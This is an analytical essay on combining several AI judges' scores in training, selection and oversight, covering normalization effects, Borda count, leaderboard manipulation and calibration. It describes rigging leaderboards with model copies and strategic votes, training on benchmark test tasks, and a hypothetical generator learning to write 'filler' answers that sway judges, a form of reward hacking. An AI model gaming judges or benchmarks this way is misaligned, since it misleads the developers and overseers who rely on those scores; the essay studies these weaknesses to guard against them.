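None of these experiments measured how often the other answers in a group reverse the order of two answers. Liu and colleagues counted how many distinct advantages each method can produce, and Hu and colleagues compared the trained models' performance. A developer could measure the reversals with the saved rewards from a single GDPO run by recalculating each pair's order with one fixed standard deviation per judge and counting the pairs whose order changes. Training a second model with those fixed scales would show whether the reversals matter.

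### When an answer changes its groupmates' rewards

So far, the judges have scored each answer alone, and only the rescaling has depended on the group. Some rewards depend on the group even before rescaling. For example, developers may reward an answer for differing from the others or for beating them in comparisons.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, proved that GRPO then pursues a different goal from the one the developer wrote down. Their analysis covers the version of GRPO that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of K answers, subtracting the group mean from an answer's reward gives

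(K − 1)/K · (own reward − average reward of the groupmates)

An answer therefore gains if its groupmates' rewards fall. With ordinary rewards this doesn't matter, because an answer can't affect what the others receive. With group-dependent rewards it can, and on average the training step follows

(expected own reward) + α · (expected total reward of the groupmates)

where α = −1/(K − 1). To raise the group's average reward, α would have to be +1. GRPO gives the second term the wrong sign, so each answer does better by lowering its groupmates' rewards, as in a tournament. Larger groups bring α closer to 0 but never make it positive.

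#### Matching the range of human opinion

Gao and colleagues tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers people gave in many countries. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would, so that repeated answers would match the country's range of opinion. The reward was

2 × (share of people who gave this answer) − (share of groupmates that gave this answer)

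The second part is meant to stop the model from always giving the most popular answer. With two answers per question, however, both lose a point if they match, and neither does if they differ. Subtracting the mean therefore cancels this penalty, leaving only the reward for popularity.

As the theory predicted, the model settled on the majority's answer. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its answers were identical. Its error, the squared distance from the human distribution, was 0.20 before training and 0.49 afterwards. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help, as the error was then 0.51. With four or eight answers per question, the error was 0.18, only slightly lower than before training.

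Gao and colleagues' alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each answer in proportion to how much it changes the group's mean reward. If R is a group's total reward, then

advantage of answer k = R(whole group) − K/(K − 1) · R(group without k)

With two answers, no comparison is available for the second term, so the method substitutes an estimate. Team-GRPO reduced the error to 0.08 with two answers per question and slightly further with four or eight. For rewards built from pairwise comparisons, it needs no extra calls to the judges.

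### Borda count as a reward

A within-group win rate, the share of other answers in its group that an answer beats, gives the same order as Borda count. Each pair of answers splits one point, so the win rates in a group always average one half. If the model improves one answer and its win rate rises, the others' rates fall by the same total amount.

No training method can therefore raise the group's mean win rate, so a developer can't use it to track progress. Win rates can still serve as rewards, because GRPO encourages the answers that beat the others, which is usually what the developer wants. Gao and colleagues class such a reward as harmless when it is the only one. Team-GRPO would be useless here, because removing an answer leaves the mean win rate at one half, so every answer would get an advantage of zero. It would fail on GDPO's normalized rewards for the same reason, since their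 mean is always zero.

When a developer adds a win rate to a reward that doesn't depend on the group, the group's size changes the balance between them. According to Gao and colleagues' theorem, GRPO multiplies the win rate's weight by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of answers per prompt. The weight doubles with two answers and rises by a seventh with eight. Going from two answers to eight therefore cuts the win rate's weight relative to the other reward by 43%, even though the developer hasn't changed the weights they set.

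*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related reward in full-scale training. Its preference model compares each answer with its seven groupmates on three learned dimensions, which roughly track qualities such as accuracy and safety. For each dimension, the method averages an answer's comparison scores and divides the average by its standard deviation across the group. It then adds the three results. Groupmates can therefore affect the order of the answers both as opponents and through the standard deviations.

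On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own, the trained model won 56.5% of comparisons after a correction for length. A model trained using GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size won 41.9%. The new method also reweights the three dimensions if one begins to dominate, so the comparison doesn't show how much the group-based reward contributed.

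### Adding a third colour

Standard training from human feedback also introduces Borda count, but in a different way. The developer first trains a reward model on comparisons, then trains the language model to score well on it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether an unpopular option in the comparisons could change what the language model learns to say.

The researchers asked a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to name its favourite colour, and simulated a population in which three in five people preferred blue to red. When the data included only those two colours, the model answered blue almost every time after standard training. They then added green, which everyone ranked directly below red. After standard training on this data, the model answered red, the Borda winner, almost every time.

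A second copy of the model was trained by self-play, which rewards each answer according to how it compares with the model's other answers. This method approximates a maximal lottery. The copy answered blue, the majority's favourite, almost every time, whether or not green was an option. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while standard training settled on green even though the preferences gave no good reason to choose it.

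The experiment demonstrates the effect clearly, but it is small and artificial. It used a single prompt, three one-word answers and 2,048 simulated comparisons for each population. The two copies were also trained with different algorithms, so the rule for combining preferences was not the only difference between them.

A short calculation shows why self-play can escape the effect even when its reward is a win rate. Let g be the share of the model's answers that are green, and count a comparison between two identical answers as half a win. Then

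red's win rate − blue's win rate = 0.5·g − 0.1

Red leads only while more than 20% of the answers are green. Green always has a lower win rate than red, so training makes it rarer. Once green's share falls below 20%, blue takes the lead, provided the model still answers blue often enough for the judges to compare it. Standard training doesn't correct itself this way, because the reward model learned from a fixed set of comparisons in which green appeared as often as the other colours.

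The pool can thus correct itself when the model can learn to stop writing the losing candidate. If another source, such as a second model, kept adding green answers to the comparisons, their share might never fall below 20%, and red would stay ahead.

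## Who can gain by changing the pool or the scores

So far, other candidates have mostly changed the winner by accident, but people can also change it deliberately. Someone may add candidates, for example by entering several models on a leaderboard. A company whose reward model is on the panel supplies some of the judgments and may exaggerate them. A developer may improve one candidate on only a few chosen criteria. Under a fixed weighted sum, adding losing candidates doesn't affect the winner, but exaggerated judgments and narrow improvements can affect it a lot. Borda count limits the effect of both, but anyone who can add candidates may be able to change its winner.

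### Adding candidates

Strategic nomination means entering a candidate to change the order of the others. Under Borda count, a judge's influence on the order of A and B grows with the number of candidates it ranks between them. Somebody who wants B to win can therefore help it by adding candidates that the judges who prefer B rank between B and A, but the judges who prefer A do not.

A slightly worse copy of B does exactly this, because judges who prefer A rank it below both. With k copies and no other candidates between A and B,

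B's lead = (1 + k) × (judges who prefer B) − (judges who prefer A)

Adding four copies of B puts B ahead even if only one judge in five prefers it. D and E acted as copies of B in the A-to-E example, because both judges ranked them directly below B.

Under min-max, B's supporter may only need to add one answer like D, which scores very low with the judges who prefer A and reasonably well with the judges who prefer B. Under pairwise majority, the supporter would have to create a cycle.

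No reasonable ranking rule completely prevents losing candidates from changing the winner by withdrawing. *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) proves this for elections in which candidates choose whether to run. *Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice* (Ehlers and Weymark, 2001) gives a shorter proof and sets out the conditions. There must be at least three potential candidates and at least two judges, and no candidate can also be a judge. The rule must accept any rankings and pick one winner from any set of entrants, using only the judges' rankings of those entrants. If every judge ranks the same entrant first, that entrant must win. Under these conditions, if no losing candidate can ever change the winner by withdrawing from the full pool, then one judge is a dictator, whose favourite entrant wins whenever all the potential candidates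 enter or only one stays out.

Unlike Arrow's theorem, which is about a complete ranking, this theorem is only about first place and the withdrawal of a single loser. Ignoring the lower places therefore doesn't solve the problem for a developer who uses best-of-n. The theorem does not cover a fixed weighted sum, which uses scores. It also doesn't show how often a loser can change the winner by withdrawing.

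In a knockout like the one in Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton's 1998 draft, a majority cycle can let a losing candidate change the winner by withdrawing. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If A meets B first, C wins the final, but if A withdraws, B wins. Whoever entered A can therefore choose whether B or C wins.

### Copies on a public leaderboard

LMArena, since renamed Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, so the ranking is close to a Borda count. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested strategic nomination on about 100,000 of the site's published votes, which cover 55 models. For each target model, they searched for the model whose copies would help the target most. This tends to be a model that the target beats more reliably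 than its rivals do. They then added ten copies of that model, with the same results as the original, and recalculated the ranking.

The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, and gains of one to seven places were typical. Models ranked just below a group with similar scores were the easiest to move, because a small change in score put them ahead of several others.

The average model in this dataset took part in roughly 3,600 votes, so an attack using ten copies of it would add about 36,000 votes, more than a third of the original total. The researchers did not try this on the live site, where the votes would take time to arrive and the operators might notice the copies.

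The same study measured the influence of models already on the leaderboard. The researchers removed one model at a time and compared the order of the rest before and after. They found that 42% of models stood at least one place higher because of a single other model. Removing a model also removes its votes, which can change the order by chance, so they compared each removal with deleting the same number of random votes. For 38% of models, another model's presence or absence produced a bigger gain than the random deletions could.

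Including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the most votes, raised six models by one to three places. Including or excluding a whole family of models moved others by up to four places. In two cases, a model rose two places when the rest of its family was included, as the clone argument predicts. These were one Gemma model and Claude 3 Sonnet. A company that releases many similar models could therefore gain a small advantage without trying to.

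Oyarhoseini and colleagues found larger changes in rank in another set of 57,477 votes from the site. Removing the most influential model moved 28 others, one of them by ten places. Removing that model also removed 6% of the votes, so chance may explain some of the movement.

#### Defences

The simplest defence that Fleisig and colleagues suggest is to stop anyone from entering many similar models at once. They also propose giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. A win by the model in place r counts as

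(1 − β) + β/r

where β sets the strength of the adjustment. If the added copies rank low, their wins over the target's rivals then do less damage. With β at 0.75, the largest possible gain fell from 15 places to 8. However, the average gain over all targets rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, and at full strength it rose to 4.39. The weights also depend on the ranking, so the rule is still pool-dependent.

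The idea comes from Nauru, a Pacific island state where a voter's first choice gets one point, the second choice gets half a point, the third choice gets a third of a point, and so on. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found strategic nomination effective in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count in some elections, but much less effective in Nauru.

#### Copies as lottery tickets

Copies can also help through luck alone. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, assume that votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so with unlimited votes the order of two models would not depend on the pool. With limited votes, each copy's score has its own random error, and the company benefits from whichever copy does best. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. A company that enters five copies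 instead raises its chance to 5 in 14, or 36%. In simulations based on the site's scores from 1 January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from a single copy.

A fixed weighted sum doesn't prevent this. If a judge's score for the same answer varies from run to run, ten copies of that answer have ten chances at an unusually high score. This isn't strictly a reversal, because the new copy wins. A developer can prevent it for exact copies by scoring the text once and reusing the result, but near-copies will still get separate scores.

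For leaderboards, Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models in advance. The leaderboard then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its company ranked above it. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and ranks one first. Even if that copy scores low by chance, the other can't finish above it, so entering the second copy gives the company almost no extra chance of winning.

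But companies may not rank their models honestly. A company might rank an open-weight model above a better closed model so that bad luck for the closed model can't push the open-weight model out of first place among open-weight models. A version that applies the correction separately within each category removes this incentive.

### Misreporting scores

AI judges usually have no stake in the result, but the people who supply them might. Voters on a public leaderboard may also favour a particular company.

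Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the main theorem about misreporting in the 1970s. It covers rules that pick one winner from the judges' rankings when at least three candidates can win. Unless such a rule has a dictator, there is some set of rankings for which replacing one judge's true ranking with a false one produces a winner that the true ranking places higher.

For example, under Borda count in the pool of five, B leads A by 6 to 5, and judge 1 ranks the answers A, C, B, E, D. If whoever controls judge 1 submits A, C, D, E, B instead, A wins with 5 points, ahead of B, D and E with 4 each.

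The theorem doesn't cover how often such chances arise or how hard they are to find. In the example, the person had to know judge 2's ranking and avoid making E tie with A. The theorem also requires every ranking to be possible. If rankings are single-peaked and the rule picks the middle judge's favourite, lying doesn't help. A judge to the right of the middle can change the result only by reporting a favourite to the left of it, which moves the winner further from the judge's real favourite.

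Scores leave more room for exaggeration than rankings do. Under the fixed sum, A beats B by 14 to 13. If judge 2 reports 0 for A and 10 for B instead of 5 and 7, B wins by 16 to 9. If the judges' scales have no upper limit, a supplier can multiply all its scores by a thousand and decide almost every result.

Within-pool normalization cancels the multiplication, and min-max also prevents any judge from adding more than its weight to a lead. In the pool of three, judge 2's false scores produce only a tie under min-max, at 1 each. But a judge can still gain by changing scores within its range. In the pool of five, where B leads 1.67 to 1.60, judge 1 can put A ahead by lowering B's score from 6 to 5.

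Z-scores limit exaggeration less, especially in large pools. A judge influences a pair of answers most by scoring them far apart and giving every other answer the score halfway between. In a pool of n answers, the normalized gap between the two is √(2n), or 5.7 in a pool of 16. With honest scores from a normal distribution, the average gap between two answers is about 1.1.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a service that trains one language model for several groups, each of which supplies a reward model. Training maximizes the weighted sum of the groups' average rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Rewards can't be negative, and each reward model's rewards must either have a maximum of 1 or add up to 1 over all possible answers.

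Groups can gain by exaggerating despite this normalization. If a group gives even its least favourite answer a positive reward, it can do better by reporting a lower reward for that answer, whatever the other groups report. Min-max would prevent this, because it already sets the lowest score to 0. But a second theorem covers that case for many common penalties, and Sun and colleagues conclude that honest reporting is still unlikely to be a group's best choice. They propose charging each group according to how much its report harms the others. That could work for paying customers, but a developer who runs all the judges doesn't need it.

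On public leaderboards, a few well-chosen votes can change which model ranks first when the leaders are close. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing three of 57,477 votes changed the top model. Fleisig and colleagues simulated adding up to 10,000 strategic votes, about a tenth of their dataset, and raised some models by as many as 20 places. Many of those votes compared two other models, because lowering a rival's score also helps the model being promoted.

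### Improving one candidate on a few criteria

A developer can also raise a model's position by training it on the benchmark's own test data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. They assumed that training gives the model a perfect score on the chosen tasks and leaves its other scores unchanged. They did this for every model, and the table gives the median number of tasks.

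| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | **44.5** | **22** |

The researchers also proved that the problem is NP-hard under Borda count and mean win rate, so unless P equals NP, no efficient method can find the optimal set of tasks for every benchmark. This hardness gives little protection in practice, because standard optimization software found the exact answer for all 4,507 models.

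The difference between the rules has a simple explanation. The leader beats nearly every other model on most tasks, but its scores are far from perfect. Suppose the leader's average win rate is 96% and the target's is 50%. If training puts the target first on a task, it needs

(0.96 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 92%

of the tasks to catch up. If their average scores are 77% and 50%, the same formula gives 54%. (These figures are chosen to match the BIG-Bench Hard medians.) Perfect scores let the target gain far more on each chosen task than it needs to beat the leader there. The arithmetic mean counts the whole gain, but win rate ignores everything beyond first place.

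The advantage therefore depends partly on the assumption of perfect scores. If training only let the target match the leader on each task, a typical target would have to train on many more tasks under the arithmetic mean. A small panel might also not show the same advantage, because the leader's win rate can be well below 100% when two or three judges disagree.

The medians also show little about models already close to the top, which have the most to gain from cheating. Pairwise majority gave the best protection against these models on BIG-Bench Hard, where 0.33% of models could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.98% under the arithmetic mean.

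These results conflict with the advice that follows from strategic nomination. Mean win rate is the hardest of the four rules to beat by improving on a few tasks, but it is also the most vulnerable to added candidates. It counts the rivals a candidate beats on each task, which limits how much any one task can contribute but lets anyone who can enter models change the count. A developer who could also add models might need to improve on fewer than 22 tasks, but Gordienko and colleagues kept the pool fixed, so they did not test this.

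HELM originally used mean win rates because its tasks had metrics with different scales. In 2025, the HELM Capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores, partly because win rates depend on which models are in the pool. However, if the results above carry over, the switch also made it easier to reach first place by training on a few tasks.

Pairwise majority avoids part of the conflict. On both benchmarks one model beat every other, so cycles did not affect first place.

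### Fillers that a generator learns to write

In the cases above, somebody tries to manipulate the result. A generator could also learn, without anybody intending it, to write fillers, which are losing answers that help another of its answers win. Whether training encourages this depends on which answers get the credit.

GRPO and GDPO usually discourage an answer that loses badly, even if it helped another answer in the group. Such fillers would fare better if all of a generator's answers shared the reward. For example, if a developer pooled answers from several generators and kept the generator that won most often, a generator whose losing answers helped its best answer win would have an advantage. Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with its effect on the group's total reward, could also encourage a filler that led the judges to score the other answers higher.

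*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that suitable fillers exist for judges that see all the candidates at once. An image generator made eight pictures for each prompt, and the model Qwen3-VL-8B chose the best. The researchers then replaced one picture with others that lost to each of the remaining seven in direct comparisons. They tried up to fifty replacements per group and, as a control, fifty near-identical versions of a single replacement. Varying the losing picture changed the winner among the other seven in a larger share of groups than the near-identical versions did, a difference of 17.6 percentage points.

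In a related test, adding one picture changed the winner about as often as adding a near-identical version or a plain grey square. The researchers found the harmful pictures only by trying many. Training also involves trying many answers, so it could select for effective fillers if they earned any credit.

Chang and colleagues' remedy is to show the judge only two pictures at a time, in both orders. Before choosing the best picture, their method removes any picture A if some picture B beats A and also beats every picture that A beats. Adding a picture that this step removes can't change the winner.

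The researchers also trained image generators with both kinds of judging. The pairwise reward, which counts each picture's wins and omits the removal step, beat the reward from judging all the pictures together by 11.4 percentage points on a separate measure of quality. But reordering the pictures also changed the judge's choice, which made the reward from judging them together noisy, so the result does not show that the generator trained on it had learned to exploit fillers.

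There seems to be no published case of a generator learning to write helpful fillers. A developer could look for one by saving the judges' scores throughout training and counting how often deleting the losing answers changes the winner. A rising count would justify a closer look, although ordinary changes in the generator's answers could also raise the count.

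## Choosing a rule for selection, reward and oversight

The right rule depends on what the developer does with the result. To pick one answer, the developer needs a reliable order at the top of the ranking. Training also uses the size of the score differences between answers. For oversight, the developer needs to know whether an output is bad, regardless of which other outputs are in the pool.

### Picking one answer

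Best-of-n selection can still work when every score is too high, as long as the leading candidates are in the right order. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge can do well on the usual measures and still get this order wrong. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help with choosing between answers to one prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved over a random pick.

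Ties caused part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of comparisons, so chance often decided the winner. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare the two answers directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the captured gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. But in a stricter test with four answers that accounted for the tokens the judge used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer alone.

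A developer could combine the two methods, using a fixed weighted sum to choose two finalists and a direct comparison to decide between them. Deleting an answer ranked below the finalists would not change the winner, but deleting the losing finalist could, because the third-placed answer would move up and might beat the winner.

### Rewarding answers in training

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) requires that a better answer get a higher reward and that the difference in reward reflect the difference in quality. A third requirement is that the same answer should earn similar credit in different groups.

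In the A-to-E example, the fixed sum puts A one point ahead of B in both pools. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces that lead to 0.46 in the group of three and 0.32 in the group of five. Without the division, the lead stays at 1. A's advantage still rises from 2 to 4.1 because the group's mean falls, but with ordinary rewards this doesn't change which answers training favours on average.

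One method in *RRC* rewards an answer for each other answer it beats in its group. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that this meets both of their requirements, since better answers win more often. It doesn't meet the third requirement, because the same answer might win seven comparisons in a weak group and two in a strong one.

### Deciding what people review

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs a day, and each gets a risk score from 0 to 100 that is a fixed weighted sum of several judges' scores. One policy sends the 5% with the highest scores to reviewers, and another sends every output that scores 80 or more.

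| | Ordinary day | Bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs scoring 80 or more | 40 | 150 |
| Reviewed under the 5% quota | 50 | 50 |
| Scoring 80 or more, but unread under the quota | 0 | 100 |
| Reviewed under the threshold | 40 | 150 |

On the ordinary day, 30 outputs score higher than one that scores 82, so reviewers read that output under either policy. On the bad day, 120 score higher, so it goes through unread under the quota. The rule has not reversed the order of any two outputs. Pool independence is not enough here because the quota makes the decision about one output depend on the others even when the ranking does not.

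The threshold catches the output on both days, but the reviewers' workload nearly quadruples. Hospitals have had this problem with a model that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the model's alerts at a fixed threshold in the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported getting too many.

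A quota equal to the earlier rate, 9% of patients, would have produced only about 600 alerts, even though the average patient was sicker by then. The study did not measure how many alerts were correct, so it can't show how many real cases the quota would have missed.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* calculated that silencing repeated alerts for eight hours after each alert would substantially reduce the total, although the share of correct alerts would still be low.

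A developer with few reviewers can keep the threshold and hold back each flagged output until someone has read it. This causes delays on days when many outputs are flagged. On days when few are flagged, the reviewers can also read random outputs from below the threshold to find out what the judges miss.

### Ways to keep the scales fixed

#### A frozen reference set

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) compares each answer with a fixed set of reference answers. Before training, the starting model writes several answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. During training, an answer's reward is the share of these reference answers that it equals or beats.

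With several judges, a developer could add up these shares, which would amount to Borda count with a fixed set of opponents. Each judge's preference between A and B would count in proportion to the number of reference answers that judge ranks between them, and the current candidate pool could not change that weight.

The method did well on programming problems, where the original reward was the share of tests a program passed. The trained model passed 32.7% of tests on average, up from 20.9% before training. Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that learns from pairs of answers, reached 30.2%. Using more reference answers improved the results. The study did not combine several judges.

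The method assumes that the reference answers cover the range of quality that matters. If the model improves until most of its answers beat the whole set, those answers all get a reward of 1, and the reward no longer distinguishes between them. Dividing by a frozen standard deviation doesn't cap the reward, but it relies on the judge's scores staying meaningful for answers much better than any in the reference set.

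Another method in *RRC* needs only a few reference answers, called anchors. A judge compares each new answer with every anchor, and the number of wins determines the answer's reward. Comparing 16 answers with one another takes 120 comparisons, while comparing each with three anchors takes 48. But three anchors allow only four different win counts, so many answers will tie. On AlpacaEval 2, Wang, Zhu and colleagues raised the result from 35.8% to 41.3% by building rewards from rankings instead of the judge's stated probabilities. They report further gains from adding anchors.

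#### A baseline answer

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, measure each judge's score from a baseline that counts as good enough for that prompt:

total(x) = sum over judges of log σ(rⱼ(x) − rⱼ(baseline))

where rⱼ is judge j's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, σ gives the probability that people prefer x to the baseline. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total ranks answers by their chance of beating the baseline on every quality. This assumes that, for a given answer, the judgments of different qualities are independent.

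The method favours balanced answers. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the baseline on each of two qualities, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but the products of their chances are 0.81 and 0.45.

The baseline also affects the exchange rate. If we treat the scores in the A-to-E example as Bradley–Terry rewards and set both baselines at 5, B wins with −0.44 against A's −0.71, because A's score from judge 2 only equals the baseline. If both baselines are 8, A wins with −3.36 against B's −3.44. Other candidates can't reverse either result, but the developer can by changing the baselines.

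In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the method beat the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both in training and in best-of-n with up to 191 answers. When the researchers used the same baseline of 0 for every prompt, in a test with one reward, the results were worse than with raw rewards. If the baseline is too low, the reward flattens early, and the same thing happens as the generator improves. If it is too high, the formula behaves like a plain sum. (The geometric mean in the forecasting leaderboards also uses a fixed baseline but never flattens.)

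If the judge becomes harsher by the same amount for every answer, rescoring the baseline cancels the change, but it doesn't correct a change in the spread of the judge's scores.

#### Calibrated probabilities

A judge's probabilities are calibrated if they match the actual share of good answers. For example, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be good. To calibrate a judge, a developer labels some answers and fits a curve from the judge's scores to the share of good answers. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) fits a separate curve for each judge and dataset, because some judges consistently score higher or lower than people do. According to Qian and colleagues, simply averaging the judges' probabilities assumes that they all share one calibration.

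Calibrating a single judge has little effect on which answer is selected, because a rising curve keeps the answers in the same order. When Landesberg calibrated five judges this way, the captured gain changed by about 0.3 percentage points on average. With several judges, calibration can change the winner. Suppose judge 1 gives answers A and B scores of 9 and 6, and judge 2 gives them 5 and 7, so A wins by 14 to 13. If calibration turns judge 1's scores into 0.95 and 0.80, and judge 2's into 0.50 and 0.85, B wins by 1.65 to 1.45. The developer still has to decide whether the two qualities being judged matter equally.

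In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used their company's judge to estimate the probability that a mathematics answer was correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then kept the calibration fixed. Training on this reward raised a small model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as training with the answer key (76.9%). Random rewards added only 0.65 percentage points.

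The calibration was less accurate when training used only problems that the model usually failed. On average, the judge gave answers a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. A change in the mix of answers can cause this even if the judge hasn't changed. Suppose half the labelled answers were good, and a certain score was four times as common among good answers as among bad ones. An answer with that score then has an 80% chance of being good. If only one in five new answers is good, the chance for the same score falls to 50%.

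*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) calibrates a whole panel together. A judge that is right with probability p gets a weight based on log(p/(1 − p)), so a judge that is right 30% of the time has as much influence as one that is right 70% of the time, but in the opposite direction. This weighting can reverse a unanimous vote. If one judge is right 70% of the time, two are right 30% of the time and all three prefer A, the weighted vote goes to B.

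Li proves that extra judges can't make the predictions worse if the developer knows exactly how reliable each judge is. In practice, the developer has to estimate that reliability. Li reports that calibrated panels of 38 to 174 judges beat their five most accurate members on all four benchmarks tested.

Those results look too good, however. On one benchmark, the majority vote was wrong in almost 30% of comparisons. After calibration, its average log loss was 0.023, so the calibrated vote can have been wrong in at most 3.3% of them. Fitting a curve to the share of votes could hardly reduce errors that much unless the same side was correct in nearly every comparison and the curve had learned which side. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for keeping inaccurate judges.

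#### Checking for drift

A fixed scale can stop distinguishing between answers. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a language model judged the reasoning of a model in training and gave 573 of 600 samples full marks, so the scores provided almost no training signal.

Changes in the judge are just as serious for oversight. If an update lowered every risk score by five points, the output that scored 82 would score 77 and would not be reviewed. Rescoring a stored set of old answers reveals a change in the judge, and labelling a sample of new answers shows whether the calibration still fits the generator.

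A developer also has to repeat these checks for each task. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that the scoring range that worked best varied between judges and datasets, and that the best way to combine the judges depended on the task and the panel.

### Rules that do not trade one judge against another

#### A veto

With a veto, each judge has its own pass mark, and an answer that fails any of them is rejected. Clarity can't make up for an incorrect answer, so the developer doesn't need to decide how much clarity offsets a given loss of correctness. Giving a length reward only to correct answers, as in the GDPO experiments, works similarly.

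A veto doesn't rank the answers that pass, so the developer needs another rule to choose among them and a plan for when none pass. Mistaken rejections also accumulate across judges. If five judges each reject 5% of good answers, and their mistakes are independent, the panel rejects about 23% of good answers.

#### The lowest score

Ranking answers by their lowest score from any judge also prevents a strength from offsetting a weakness, but it requires the judges to use comparable scales. In the A-to-E example, B wins with a lowest score of 6, against 5 for A. If judge 2 gave every answer two more points, A's lowest score would be 7 and A would win. The fixed sum would still favour A by one point.

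TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) present a condition that the lowest-score rule violates: adding the same bonus to every entry in one column of a decision table should not change the choice. If judge 2 scored out of 100 instead, its scores for A and B would be 50 and 70, so judge 1's scores would be the lowest for both and would alone determine their order. Min-max normalization would put the judges on the same scale, but other candidates could then affect the result.

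Researchers have used worst-case ensembles of reward models, which take the lowest score any member gives, to stop a language model from exploiting one reward model's mistakes. In 2023, Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles help to mitigate over-optimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Taking the lowest score doesn't catch a mistake that every member makes, and judges often share mistakes. In a best-of-n experiment, Afrin and Shihab found no reliable difference between the lowest score and the plain mean.

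#### Pairwise majority with ties

Pairwise majority uses only each judge's ranking of the candidates, so it doesn't need common units or pass marks. A developer should report its ties and cycles instead of forcing a ranking that hides them. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues write in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that LMArena shows models as tied when the confidence intervals of their scores overlap.

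Haghtalab and colleagues also show that two populations with the same pairwise majorities can differ in how many users like the top-ranked models. In one of their examples, 60% of users rank six models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In another, ten groups of users have more varied opinions, but every pairwise majority is still 60%. Both examples give the ranking a to f. In the varied population, every user's favourite is among the top three, while in the divided one, 40% of users dislike all three. Similarly, if two of a panel's five judges check for safety, the panel's top-ranked models could be ones that both safety judges rank low. The developer should therefore keep the individual judgments or give the safety judges a veto.

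### Comparing the rules

No rule has every desirable property. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules for choosing under uncertainty by the conditions they satisfy. In such problems, the options correspond to candidates and the possible states of the world correspond to judges. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

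- It has pool independence.
- It treats the judges equally.
- Adding a judge whose scores for the current answers duplicate another judge's changes nothing.
- If no judge scores Z below X and at least one scores it higher, Z ranks above X.
- Its ranking is consistent, so two answers that both tie with a third also tie with each other.

The proof uses three answers and three judges. Judges 2 and 3 give the same scores to X and Y, but not to Z.

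| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With only the first two judges, swapping them turns X's scores into Y's, so X and Y must tie. Adding judge 3 can't break the tie, because it duplicates judge 2 on these two answers. Adding Z to the pool can't break it either. If the pool contains only Y and Z, swapping judges 1 and 3 turns Y's scores into Z's, so these also tie, and adding X can't change that. X must therefore tie with Z. But Z should rank above X, because it scores at least as high with every judge and higher with judge 2.

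The fixed sum fails the condition on duplicate judges. If judge 2 appears twice in the A-to-E example, B beats A by 20 to 19. Using the lowest score is unaffected by duplicate judges but fails the fourth condition, since X and Z tie at 1.

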